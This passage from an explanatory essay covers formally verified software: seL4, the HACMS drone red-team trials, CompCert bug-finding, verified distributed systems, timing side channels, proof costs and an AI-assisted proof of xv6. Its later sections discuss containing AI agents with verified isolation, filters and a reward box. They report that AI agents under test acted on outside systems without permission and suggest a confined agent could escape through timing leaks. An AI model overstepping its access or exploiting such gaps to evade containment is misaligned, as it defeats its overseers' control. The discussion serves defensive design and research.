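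In August 2021, DARPA let a wider group of attackers try to hack the quadcopter at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. Gernot Heiser (2021), whose team had worked on it, announced that the hackers had failed "comprehensively". DARPA still said in 2025 that nobody had hacked the system. These claims come from the people who built and funded it, but they have published the software, so others can look for weaknesses.

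### What so few trials can show

The red team assessed two aircraft after three phases, which makes six assessments at most. A team with a 39% chance of breaking in each time would still fail all six times in about 5% of cases (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05), so by the usual statistical standard, six failures can't rule out a success rate that high. The trials were also not independent, because the same team attacked related systems and told the researchers what it found so that they could fix it before the next round.

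The comparison with the original vehicles is more informative, but the researchers had changed many things at once. The original quadcopter accepted unencrypted commands, so encrypting commands and checking who sent them would have stopped some of the attacks without any formal proof. So the trials cannot separate the benefit of verification from that of a competent redesign.

Phase 2 is the best evidence for seL4 itself. The attackers failed because they couldn't get from Linux to anything else. Encrypting the radio link could not have stopped them, since they were already inside the mission computer. An unverified kernel of similar design might also have withstood six weeks of attack, but the proof gives a reason to expect the same result for attacks that nobody tried.

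That reason holds only under the project's assumptions. HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded jamming and physical attacks. It also treated every command from an authorised operator as legitimate, even a command to crash, so it offered no protection against an attacker who had stolen an operator's identity. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes another threat to drones that neither the HACMS approach nor monitoring during flight can stop by itself.

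### A simple controller behind a complex one

Isolation kept attackers away from the flight software. Two other design patterns let a small verified part limit a large unverified part that itself controls something important.

Klein described the first, the simplex architecture, to Muehlhauser. A complex controller flies the vehicle, and a much simpler one checks whether it is still within safe limits. If the complex controller fails for any reason, including an attack, the simple one takes over and does something safe, such as landing in a free spot.

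The difficult part is deciding when to take over. Suppose a drone must not cross a fence. It flies straight towards it at 10 metres per second, can speed up or brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the simple controller checks it every tenth of a second. Waiting until the drone reaches the fence would be too late. The simple controller has to allow for the worst thing that the complex one could do before the next check, which is to accelerate as hard as possible:

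1. In a tenth of a second, the drone would travel 1.025 metres and reach 10.5 metres per second.
2. Braking from that speed takes 10.5² / (2 × 5) = 11.025 metres.
3. The simple controller must therefore take over if the fence is less than 12.05 metres away.

Let d be the drone's distance to the fence, v its speed and a its maximum braking. The invariant is d ≥ v²/(2a), which means the drone can still stop in time. At each check, the complex controller stays in control only if there is enough room for the invariant to hold until the next check, whatever that controller does. Otherwise the simple controller brakes, which reduces d and v²/(2a) at the same rate, so the invariant still holds.

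The proof assumes nothing about the complex controller, which could even be a neural network trained to hit the fence. It does require correct measurements of position and speed, working brakes, and a known safe state, in this case hovering in place. The complex controller must also be unable to tamper with the simple one, which a verified kernel can guarantee. The safety guarantee means the drone can never approach the fence at full speed, even when there is a good reason to.

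The helicopter's permitted area, which Rockwell Collins describes as a rectangle on the map, worked in a similar way. The mission computer rejected any route that would leave the area. During flight, it also compared the helicopter's position and speed with the boundary, and if the helicopter was about to cross it, the computer made the helicopter circle inside the area.

### A proved filter in front of every action

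The other pattern is the small filter that Klein proposed for protecting a log. A filter checks each request before it takes effect, while a simplex controller lets actions happen and intervenes when their results become dangerous. Filters suit computer systems because a request to write to a file is easy to recognise and refusing it usually does no harm. Refusing a command to a helicopter in flight is riskier, since doing nothing may also be dangerous.

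Suppose a company lets a learned agent pay its suppliers, but wants to limit the damage if the agent goes wrong. It can use a filter that tracks s, the total paid so far that day in euros, and allows a payment of r only if s + r ≤ 1,000. Rejecting single payments above €100 would not be enough, because the agent could still make a thousand payments of €100. With the daily limit, s ≤ 1,000 is an invariant, because it holds in the morning, when s = 0, and each permitted payment preserves it. A person could check this proof in a minute, and it covers every agent, however clever, provided that all payments go through the filter and the agent cannot alter s.

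The filter does not stop the agent from paying €1,000 a day to a fraudster. To prevent that, the company would have to state which payments are legitimate. A list of approved suppliers would help, but the agent could still pay one of them for goods that never arrived.

### Harm through permitted channels

*Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), written by seL4 researchers and a company that sells similar kernels, sets out three things that someone has to prove before the untrusted parts of a system can be ignored. The system must start in the configuration its designers intended, its trusted parts must do their job, and it must keep the desired property whatever the untrusted parts do with the authority they have. The last proof assumes that the untrusted parts are malicious, so it needs no information about how they work.

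Isolation is very attractive for AI because it doesn't require specifying the behaviour of a large neural network, which nobody knows how to do. In the quadcopter test, the red team was a better stand-in for an AI agent than the untrusted camera software, which only looked for objects of a given colour. The team were skilled people with full control of Linux who were actively trying to break out. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents under test had acted on outside organisations' systems without permission. Verified isolation could prevent some such incidents if its designers have correctly listed what the agent may access.

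However, an agent must be able to affect something to be useful, and an isolation proof does not cover harm done through the channels that the designers leave open. On the quadcopter, the camera software could send the rest of the aircraft only the coordinates of boxes around the objects it had found. seL4 could guarantee that nothing else got through but not that the boxes were in the right places.

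In one of its flight modes, the helicopter circles the point its camera is aimed at. A faulty or hostile camera program could in principle use this mode to steer the helicopter without breaking any isolation rule. Rockwell Collins gives this mode as one reason for checking the boundary continuously during flight. The boundary would limit where the program could steer the helicopter, but the program could still send it somewhere it should not go within the boundary.

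The same problem arises for an AI that only answers questions. Kumar (2019), in *Verification / Security / Containment*, presented a verified "box" for such a system, based on a proposal by the researcher Stuart Armstrong. The AI receives a number that is the product of two primes, such as 15, and has to find the primes. The box then makes a random choice:

- Half the time, it shows the answer to the user and gives the AI no reward.
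- Otherwise, it erases the answer and gives a reward of 1 if the two numbers multiply to 15.

The AI earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it should gain nothing by using the answer to manipulate people. Kumar's theorem guarantees, down to the box's machine code, that the box gives rewards as specified and that the user sees nothing from the AI except two numbers.

The specification on Kumar's slides has a small loophole. Because 1 × 15 is also 15, the AI can earn the full reward without finding any primes. The proof cannot reveal this, because the code correctly implements the specification. The theorem also does not show that a system trained with these rewards would have no interest in its readers.

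An output of two numbers can do little harm, but people will want more than numbers from an AI. If the permitted answer is a computer program or a medical treatment plan, a harmful answer can have the same format as a helpful one. Kumar says the purposes of containment include experiments on early forms of advanced AI and use as a fallback, but that containment is not a complete solution to controlling AI.

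### Proofs about the code that trains a model

Verification can also cover the software that trains a neural network. In 2017, Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill built a training system called Certigrad in a proof assistant. They wanted to rule out programming errors, which are hard to notice in machine learning because a faulty program may simply learn a little worse.

Training usually works by measuring how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusting the weights to reduce it. These measurements are called gradients. Calculating them exactly is often too slow, so the program estimates them from random samples. Certigrad has a proof that these estimates are right on average, but the proof assumes exact numbers, and the computer rounds them. Certigrad trained a small image model about as well as TensorFlow, a standard tool.

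Correct gradients determine little about the resulting model. Suppose a model with one weight predicts y = wx. Its squared error on an example is (wx − y)², and the gradient is 2x(wx − y). Given the examples x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4, training brings w close to 2. If someone reverses the signs of both values of y, the same program brings w close to −2. The gradients are correct in both cases, but if y is the angle of a steering wheel, one of the two models turns it the wrong way.

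A verified training program removes one possible cause of bad behaviour, just as CompCert removes miscompilation.

### Verified foundations in 2025 and 2026

Companies have begun to put verified software underneath systems that may include AI. Collins Aerospace (2025) reports a first integration of seL4 with RapidEdge, its mission software for aircraft. RapidEdge runs autonomous behaviours and sends commands to a separate autopilot, much like the mission computers in HACMS. However, autonomous behaviours do not necessarily use machine learning, and a first integration is far from a fielded system.

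Amazon's cloud business, AWS, applies formal verification on a larger scale. Byron Cook, who leads its work on formal methods, told The Cognitive Revolution about a new hypervisor, a program that keeps virtual machines apart on the same computer. Amazon's researchers have proved a number of its properties in Isabelle, the proof assistant used for seL4. Cook also described a filter that AWS already uses, an interpreter that reads a customer's rules and allows or refuses each request a program makes to an AWS service. It makes more than a billion decisions a second, and Cook says his colleagues have proved it correct with respect to the meaning of the rule language. A customer can still write the wrong rules, so AWS also offers tools that analyse what a set of rules permits.

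At the end of 2025, AWS announced a similar service for AI agents, in which customers write formal rules about what an agent may do. Another AWS product translates documents such as a company's leave policy into logic and checks an AI system's answers against that logic. A mistake in the translation can let a wrong answer pass.

The host asked whether such methods could keep an AI from hacking its way out of a box. Fisher replied that they would help if people were completely focused on that goal. Cook was less sure that people would stay that focused. He recalled a company that had kept its device drivers outside the kernel, where a faulty driver could do less damage. This made some games run more slowly, so the company moved the drivers back in.

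## Attempts to break verified software

The HACMS red team attacked two aircraft a few times. Other researchers have spent months searching verified programs for failures, or years of processor time testing them. They have found a few dozen failures, but none contradicts a proved theorem. The causes were wrong specifications, false assumptions, unproved code and faulty tools.

### Random programs for C compilers

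Csmith is a tool that generates random C programs to test compilers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, describe how they used it:

1. Csmith generates a program that ends by printing a checksum, a single number calculated from the final values of its global variables.
2. Several compilers translate the program.
3. A script runs all the translations and compares the checksums.
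4. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote suggests which.

Testers can compare compilers without knowing the right answer in advance, but the comparison only works if the test program has exactly one meaning. The 1999 C standard contains 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 cases where the compiler may choose between several options. If a test program depended on any of these, two compilers could produce different results and both be correct.

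Most of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code deal with this problem. If a non-negative number i might be too large for an array t of ten elements, Csmith writes t[i % 10], because the remainder after division by ten always lies between 0 and 9. It replaces arithmetic that might overflow with calls to functions that check first. It also keeps track of what each pointer might refer to, and discards any new piece of code that would make the program unsafe. Loops need a second check, because if a loop writes through a pointer and then sets the pointer to null, the first pass is harmless but the second is an error. Csmith analyses each loop again when it is complete, and deletes code from the end until the program is safe.

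Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of eleven compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used open-source compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning. One version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, compiled a comparison of 1 with 255 so that the result was that 1 is larger.

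CompCert was one of the eleven. Version 1.6 miscompiled this function:

```
int bar(unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

Yang and colleagues found six similar bugs in CompCert, all in the unproved code that handled programs before the verified passes. One affected a function that returned the result of `-1 <= (1 && x)`. Since `1 && x` is always 0 or 1, the function should always return 1. CompCert compared the two sides as unsigned numbers, which turned −1 into 4,294,967,295, so the function returned 0. Partly in response to these bugs, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover C's conversions between integer types.

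Two other bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. For a function with a lot of local data, the compiler produced an instruction containing the number −44,432. The instruction has only 16 bits for this number, so the lowest possible value is −32,768, but the model omitted this limit. CompCert's developers had relied on the assembler to reject such numbers, and it did, so no faulty executable resulted.

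By early 2011, Yang and colleagues could no longer find any wrong code from the development version of CompCert, after about six CPU-years of testing with Csmith. CompCert was the only compiler they tested for which this was true. They found bugs in the middle stages of all ten other compilers, where most optimisation takes place, but none in CompCert's. This is some of the best evidence that a proof makes a practical difference, because they used the same tool to test verified and unverified compilers.

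The comparison has limits, partly because CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM and so has fewer chances to go wrong. Unverified compilers can also become very reliable on such tests. In an experiment with a million programs, LLVM 2.7 produced wrong code in 0.03% of tests. The rate fell to 0.0002% in LLVM 2.8, after LLVM's developers had fixed many of the bugs that Csmith found.

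Csmith also covered only part of the C language. It generated no floating-point numbers, function pointers, strings or recursive functions, so it could not have made either of Campbell's two discoveries in the 2011 version of CompCert. One concerned a call through a function pointer, and the other concerned an expression that mixed integers with floating-point numbers.

### Three verified distributed systems

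A distributed system is a group of computers that work together over a network. Many such systems keep several copies of the same data so that the service keeps running when one computer crashes. The protocols that keep these copies consistent are hard to get right, so they are worth proving correct.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes. IronFleet and Verdi each make a group of servers behave like a single machine. Chapar stores data with a weaker guarantee, that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause.

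The researchers read the code, specifications and documentation, and looked for assumptions that might be false. They also wrote a tool that tests the systems under the worst conditions the operating system's rules allow. It duplicates and reorders network messages, interrupts disk writes halfway and returns spurious errors. When they found a bug in one system, they checked whether the others had it too. In total, they found 16 bugs.

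| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A request could take effect twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A crash of the prover counted as a successful proof |
| Assumptions about the outside world | 11 | A server expected each request to arrive in one piece |

All eleven bugs in the last row arose in what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer. Nine of them could make servers crash or hang. One of the worst lost data in Verdi, which saved a complete copy of its state to disk after every 1,000 events. The unproved code that did this emptied the old copy before the new one was safely stored, so a crash between the two steps destroyed both.

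Chapar had a different problem. Its proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by UDP, a simple protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. The researchers broke Chapar's guarantee as follows:

1. Anna stores the value "old" and then replaces it with "new".
2. Ben reads "new" and posts a reply.
3. The network delivers Anna's first message again, and one server replaces "new" with "old".
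4. Clara, who uses that server, can read Ben's reply but not the value he was replying to.

In one case, the code that crashed had itself been proved correct. When a Verdi server has been offline, a verified function lists the requests the server missed. The function calls itself once for each request, and each call takes up space on the stack, a limited region of memory. With more than 500,000 missed requests, the stack overflowed. The proof was sound, but it did not cover how much memory the function would need.

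IronFleet's specification did not require the system to filter out repeated requests. Suppose a client asks the system to add 1 to a counter, gets no answer and sends the request again. If both copies arrive, the counter should still go up only once. IronFleet's code did filter out repeats, but when the researchers disabled the filter by changing seven lines, the modified program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug. The two groups, both experts, disagreed about what a standard term in the specification meant.

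The worst tool bug was in the program that managed IronFleet's proofs. It stopped reading the verifier's output at the line giving the number of errors, so it missed a later line reporting that the prover had crashed. If the prover crashed every time, the tool would accept any program, even one containing an obviously false assertion. The researchers discovered the bug because the IronFleet package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover could not start. None of the serious tool bugs was in the part of a verifier that reasons about proofs.

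Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs during their search, which lasted more than eight months, and found none. By contrast, a year's bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. Even so, the absence of protocol bugs suggests that the proofs worked where they applied. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs. Its developers had proved that every message would fit into a network packet, while Verdi had two bugs caused by oversized messages.

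### Secrets that leak through timing

The 2009 theorem about seL4 and the later proof of confidentiality leave out time. A program can therefore learn another program's secrets by measuring how long its own operations take. Most such leaks involve a cache of recently used data. Suppose two programs share a cache with two slots, A and B:

1. The attacker reads some of her own data, which fills both slots.
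2. The victim runs. If a secret bit is 0, it reads data that goes into slot A, and if the bit is 1, it reads data that goes into slot B. Either way, it pushes out some of the attacker's data.
3. The attacker reads her data again and times each access. The slow one shows which slot the victim used, and so reveals the bit.

The victim never sent a message, and the kernel met its specification. Heiser explains that the official description of a processor's instructions deliberately omits timing, so a proof based on it cannot rule out timing leaks.

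The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, leak secrets by exploiting the way modern processors save time, which is to predict the outcome of a test and continue before the result is available. Suppose a program reads entry i of a table only if i is within bounds. If the processor wrongly predicts that it is, it may read a secret stored beyond the table and use it to choose another address to load. The processor cancels these steps when it detects the error, but the loaded data stays in the cache. A proof that the program never reads outside the table would hold for the program's official behaviour but would not prevent the leak.

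Researchers at UNSW developed a defence called time protection. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, summarises it in three measures:

- The operating system divides the caches outside the processor core among the programs, so that no program can push out another's data.
- It resets everything inside the core when it switches from one program to another.
- It makes every switch take the same time.

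The last measure is needed because the time a reset takes can depend on what the previous program did. If resets took anywhere from 10 to 30 microseconds, the delay could reveal something about the previous program to the next one. The kernel therefore always waits until 30 microseconds have passed.

Software alone cannot provide full time protection on current processors because they have no way to reset all the state that programs share inside a core, according to *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* on Heiser's blog. Researchers at ETH Zurich added an instruction to an open-source processor to reset this state, and the blog describes the change as easy and cheap.

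The proof that seL4 enforces time protection was still unfinished in September 2026. Sison reports in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* that the researchers had to rethink how to verify one key aspect of time protection down to the C code. Their earlier approach had broken many of the existing proofs.

### Faults around the seL4 proofs

A mistaken assumption can also undermine what a theorem covers, as in the crash caused by cache maintenance. The seL4 Foundation fixed another bug of this kind in the same release, in July 2026. On some Arm processors, the kernel failed to preserve one register properly when it switched between threads running at the privilege level of a guest operating system. With the right timing, one such thread could change a value that another was about to read. The bug affected verified configurations because the proofs assume that this switching works.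 The Foundation rated its severity as medium because it involved a single register and ordinary programs could not exploit it.

An unverified configuration of seL4 for x86 processors had a much worse fault that let a malicious guest system, working with the program that managed it, make the kernel run code of their choice with full privileges. The July 2024 release also fixed security bugs, all of them in unverified configurations or parts of the kernel, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024). Researchers found some of the faults repaired in 2026 by extending the proofs to code already in use.

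Some assumptions rest on human reasoning. The seL4 proof assumes that memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs, and the researchers justified this by proving certain conditions about the kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the group at UNSW that created seL4, admits that Isabelle does not check whether the list of conditions is complete, so there is "potential for human error".

Looking for such faults now takes much less effort with AI systems. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 issues in more than 1,000 open-source projects and classed 6,202 of them as high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic and six security firms checked 1,752 of these and confirmed more than 90%.

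The closest equivalent for seL4 to Csmith's testing of CompCert is the audit of unproved code before version 17.0.0. The seL4 Foundation does not say how many of the problems were reported by Anthropic or whether an AI model found them. Its announcement is consistent with the proved code having held up, but it is not a measured result like Csmith's six CPU-years of testing.

An experiment by Anthropic shows that a written requirement helps with finding bugs as well as with proving software correct. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the company tested Claude Mythos 5 on old versions of four software libraries with 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the program was supposed to follow. The model found eight of the bugs when it had to work out the rule from the code and then attempt an informal proof, and all 21 when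 the researchers supplied the rule. Some of the newer models could recall older bugs without seeing the code, so the scores may overstate their skill, but memory alone does not explain the difference.

The same project found new bugs in software that other programs rely on. One was in the part of Linux that checks small programs before the kernel runs them, and another was in the compiler for Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. A third, in a security component called Caliptra, could have allowed a chip to run unapproved firmware. These pieces of software do a similar job to the trusted base of a proof, though none is verified software of the same kind as seL4.

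### Do failures gather at the edges?

The table groups the failures by cause. Faults fall under "false assumption" if the proof relied on what failed, and under "unproved code" if the theorem did not cover the faulty part.

| Cause | CompCert | Distributed systems | seL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete specification | Missing limit in the PowerPC model; Campbell's gaps in the meaning of C | Repeated requests; a test of a client program that could never fail | Time missing from the model |
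| False assumption | None reported | Eleven bugs in the shim layer | Cache maintenance; the unprotected register |
| Unproved code | Six bugs before the verified passes | None reported | Code execution in the x86 kernel |
| Faulty tool | None reported | Three bugs in IronFleet's tools | None reported |

It is to some extent true by definition that verified software fails outside what its proof guarantees. If a theorem is correct and its assumptions hold, the property it guarantees cannot fail, so any failure must involve an incorrect theorem, a false assumption, or a property the theorem doesn't guarantee.

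None of these studies found a proof checker that had accepted an invalid proof. Fonseca and colleagues traced the 16 bugs they found to parts of the trusted base that typically have only a few hundred lines, although the whole base includes millions of lines of operating-system code. However, they had decided in advance not to look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier. Their result is therefore good evidence that the interface is dangerous, but weak evidence that the rest of the trusted base is safe.

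Faults can also appear in verified code, so someone who inspects only the unproved code can miss them. The function that overflowed Verdi's stack was verified, and Campbell found a mistake in a proved part of CompCert that the proof had not caught because the specification contained the same mistake.

A search that finds no bugs doesn't prove that there are none. If a million independent random tests all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about three in a million, at the usual 95% confidence level, and that limit doesn't apply to inputs that the tests never produce. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, describes bugs in open-source libraries that years of testing had missed. Claude found them while trying to prove that the libraries would not crash. One of them, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more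 than 2 gigabytes of memory.

The lack of a demonstrated attack is weak evidence that a system is secure. Researchers had warned for two years that a feature of Apple's M1 processor could reveal the contents of memory, but according to Heiser's blog, the company did not seem to care. Other researchers then used the same feature to extract encryption keys, in an attack called GoFetch.

### Proofs about learned agents

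After a proof, the remaining doubt about a system lies in φ, ψ and the trusted base. This is a great improvement if they are easier to check than the system itself, as they were for the distributed systems. After their study, Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for the interfaces, specifications and tools that detected 13 of the 16 bugs. One of the tests switches off random parts of a program and repeats the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the specification probably omits something that the programmer thought important.

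These methods would be harder to use on a learned agent. A tester can disable the lines of code that filter out repeated requests, but a neural network has no line of code that makes a car slow down near a school. Comparing several versions may also work less well, because networks trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

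Confining an agent is more promising, because the proof is then about ordinary software. But the studies in this section mostly show how well verified software withstands accidents, random tests and a few months of human effort. A capable agent could search for a false assumption in the proof. For example, it might pass a secret to another program through the timing of its memory accesses, without breaking any rule that seL4 currently enforces. AI models have already found flaws in the checkers and security components of widely used systems, so designers of verified confinement software would have to assume that the confined agent can do the same.

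## What the proofs cost, and what AI-written proofs change

Klein and colleagues report that the seL4 team spent about 2.2 person-years designing and writing the kernel and about 20 proving it correct.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Haskell version of the kernel, including design, documentation and testing | About 2 |
| C version | About 0.2 |
| Abstract specification | About 0.3 |
| Setting up the translation from Haskell into Isabelle | About 0.25 |
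| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | Under 3 |
| Proof tools, libraries and formal models of programming languages | About 9 |

The two refinement proofs account for 11 of the 20 person-years, and tools and libraries for the other nine. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives a total of about 25 person-years, but that figure also covers the kernel's design, documentation and code. The rows of the table add up to just under 23. Neither source itemises the remainder, which may just be rounding.

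Klein and colleagues expected that a second team could verify a similar kernel in six person-years, or write and verify it in eight. A standard formula predicted that writing a kernel of this size without any proof would take four person-years, so they described eight as only twice the cost of ordinary software. This comparison is generous to verification, because they had written seL4 in 2.2 person-years. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later estimated in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that verification costs about five times as much as good conventional engineering.

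Potts and colleagues put the cost of the correctness proof at $362 per line of code and that of the security proofs at $78. They compare this with a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for designing, writing and certifying software at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. In 2009, Klein and colleagues had put the rule of thumb for the same level at $10,000. The proofs therefore cost 44% or 4% of the conventional amount, depending on which figure is used. Proof is cheaper either way, but by much less if the figure is $1,000, especially since that also covers writing the software.

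### The price of a change

Code can change while it is being verified. seL4 changed several times during its verification, and Klein and colleagues recorded how much work some of the changes took.

| Change | Size | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations that users cannot observe | Small | Low, and roughly proportional to the size of the change |
| A system call that performs a short series of existing calls | One day of design and programming | Less than a person-week |
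| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the Haskell code changed and another 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

A reply capability lets a thread that has received a request answer the sender once. The kernel creates it when the request arrives and deletes it after use. Before reply capabilities were added, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, and many invariants depended on those conditions. The team had to prove that the conditions also held in many new places. Where they did not, it had to write special proofs or change an invariant and prove it again for the whole kernel.

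Klein and colleagues put the effort for this change at 17% of the original proof effort. The change took one person-year, which is 17% of about six, so they must have meant a smaller total than the 11 person-years in the first table. Interrupts and page tables took 32% of the effort up to that point but involved about ten times as much code. Reply capabilities therefore took at least five times as much effort per line.

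The number of lines of code in a kernel is a poor guide to how much work it takes to verify, because every operation has to preserve every invariant. For example, a kernel with 50 operations and 150 invariants would need 7,500 small proofs.

- A new operation that needs no new invariants adds 150 proofs.
- A new invariant adds 50, one for each existing operation.
- A large feature that increases both numbers by a fifth, to 60 and 180, brings the total to 10,800, an increase of 44%.

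Most of these proofs are trivial because most operations never touch the data that a given invariant describes. The changes that take a lot of work are those that make an old invariant false, as adding reply capabilities did.

People can change verified code, but the effort required depends mainly on how many invariants the change affects. Verified code should also need no more bug fixes, which removes one common reason to change it. None of the recorded changes to verified code is comparable to retraining, which can change every weight in a network at once.

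### When the statement doubles

*Provably Trustworthy Systems* summarises three studies of how the seL4 proofs grew:

- The length of a system call's specification is proportional to the length of the C code that implements it.
- The work needed for a proof is proportional to the proof's length.
- The length of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves.

The evidence for the square law comes from *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015), which analysed 15,018 lemmas (intermediate theorems) from seL4 and two other large software proofs. Together, the lemmas had about 215,000 lines of proof. The study measured a statement's size by the number of different definitions in it. Within each project, a statement with twice as many definitions needed about four times as many lines of proof,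 but the number of lines needed for a given size varied widely between projects.

The pattern was usually clear only when the researchers ignored definitions that a statement contained but its proof never used. Suppose a lemma says that the scheduler's queue stays in order when a thread that has just received a message is added to it. If the same argument works for any thread, the definition of "has just received a message" doesn't count. A planner working before the proof exists would have to guess which definitions to leave out. A later study of a whole archive of Isabelle proofs found that the square law fitted well in only about 50 of some 200 entries, although proofs about software were prominent among the best fits.

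Taken together, the three results suggest that the work of verifying a program grows with the square of its length. Klein and colleagues stop short of using this to make predictions, because the studies measured somewhat different things. Still, it is worth working out what it would mean. If a program of 8,700 lines takes 11 person-years:

- A program ten times as long takes 1,100 person-years.
- Ten separate programs of 8,700 lines take 110 person-years altogether.
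- A program of a million lines, the size of the A380's fly-by-wire software, takes about 145,000 person-years.

These figures are far too crude to serve as estimates, but they show how much dividing a system into parts that people can verify separately can help. The gain disappears if a statement about one part has to include the details of all the others. Klein told Muehlhauser that his team could at first make little use of abstraction because everything in a microkernel is closely connected. Abstraction helped later, in the proof of integrity, which took one-twentieth as much effort as the original verification.

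The square law also makes it misleading to compare projects by their lines of proof per line of code, as Heiser has warned. In 2009, seL4 had about 23 lines of proof for each line of C. With the same people and tools, a kernel half as long would have needed about a quarter of the proof, or only 11 or 12 lines per line of C. A low ratio may therefore mean only that the program is small. The ratio also depends on how much people prove. seL4's ratio later rose to about 60 because the researchers added proofs about security and other properties.

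### Verifying a kernel after the fact

In 2014, Muehlhauser asked Klein whether anyone was likely to verify a program as complex as seL4 but not designed for verification. Klein thought it unlikely at the time but said this could change in five to ten years. He also doubted that it was desirable, because if the proof reveals a serious problem after everything else is finished, it may be too late to fix it.

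Twelve years later, in September 2026, two researchers at MIT published such a proof, which AI agents had written under their direction. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes how they used Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code and the proof assistant Rocq to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching.

The xv6 kernel is about as long as seL4 but does many things that seL4's designers ruled out or moved elsewhere to make the proof manageable.

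| | seL4 in 2009 | xv6 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Processor cores | One | Eight |
| Interrupts while the kernel runs | Mostly disabled | Allowed |
| File system and disk driver | Outside the kernel | Inside the kernel and the proof |
| What the theorem is about | C code | Machine code |
| Length of the proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines, of which tools generated about 330,000 |

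The xv6 proof has to handle several cores running kernel code at once, which the seL4 team avoided. Suppose a counter holds 5 and two cores each try to add 1. If both read 5 before either writes, both write 6 and one addition is lost. Kernels prevent this with a lock, a word in memory that is 0 when the lock is free and 1 when a core has taken it.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich reason about locks with concurrent separation logic. In this method, the prover may let a piece of code use a memory location only if she can show that the code owns it. For the counter, the argument goes like this:

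1. While the lock is free, the counter belongs to the lock.
2. A core takes the lock with an instruction that writes 1 and fetches the old value in a single step. If the old value was 0, the core now owns the counter.
3. The core adds 1. No other core can own the counter at this point, so the prover can reason as if there were only one core.
4. The core sets the lock back to 0 and thereby returns the counter to it.

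The prover can verify one function at a time and combine the results using a general theorem about the logic, so she never has to list all the orders in which the cores might act.

### What the xv6 theorem covers

The main theorem concerns what a user sees on the console. If she types "echo hello world", the system can respond only with "hello world" or one of several listed errors. The theorem also covers other commands, files and power failures. For example, if she saves a word to a file and the machine restarts, a later search of the file must find the word.

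This theorem is stronger than it sounds, because it can be true only if much of the system works. The kernel has to start correctly, load the right program from the disk and keep programs from damaging each other's memory, and the shell has to interpret the command correctly. Since the theorem is about the compiled kernel and programs, the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. The result still depends on Rocq, the model of the hardware and a short program that converts the compiled kernel into a form Rocq can read.

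Kaashoek and Zeldovich also proved that no ordinary program can corrupt the kernel, whatever instructions it contains. The proof covers every instruction that a program might run and shows that either the program keeps running within its own memory or the kernel regains control. They had assumed that a core is always active while it runs an ordinary program, but RISC-V has an instruction that lets such a program put the core to sleep. This is harmless because the next timer interrupt wakes the core, but they had to change the invariant to allow it.

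The theorem has important gaps:

- It contains no liveness property, meaning a guarantee that something will eventually happen. A system that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it does respond.
- It contains no noninterference property, so one program might be able to learn another's secrets. seL4 has had a proof of this kind for years.
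- It assumes that writes to memory become visible to other cores in a fairly strict order. The RISC-V standard permits processors that are less strict.
- If the user overwrites the shell or runs a program that the theorem doesn't cover, the kernel stays intact but the console may show anything. An unverified program in xv6's sandbox could even print a fake prompt.

These gaps make it hard to say which kernel has the stronger guarantee. The xv6 proof covers more of the hardware and extends to application programs, while the seL4 proofs include confidentiality and a complete abstract specification of the kernel.

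### Was the code really left alone?

Kaashoek and Zeldovich say they changed almost nothing in xv6 except to fix bugs. In difficult cases they made the proof fit the code. For instance, when xv6 loads a program, it reads the program's size from a file that an attacker may have written. A large enough size would make the kernel try to use a reserved page at the top of memory and crash. The code doesn't specifically check for this, but the crash can't happen because the kernel would first have to fill all the memory below that page, and the machine doesn't have that much. The proof includes this argument, so nobody had to add a check.

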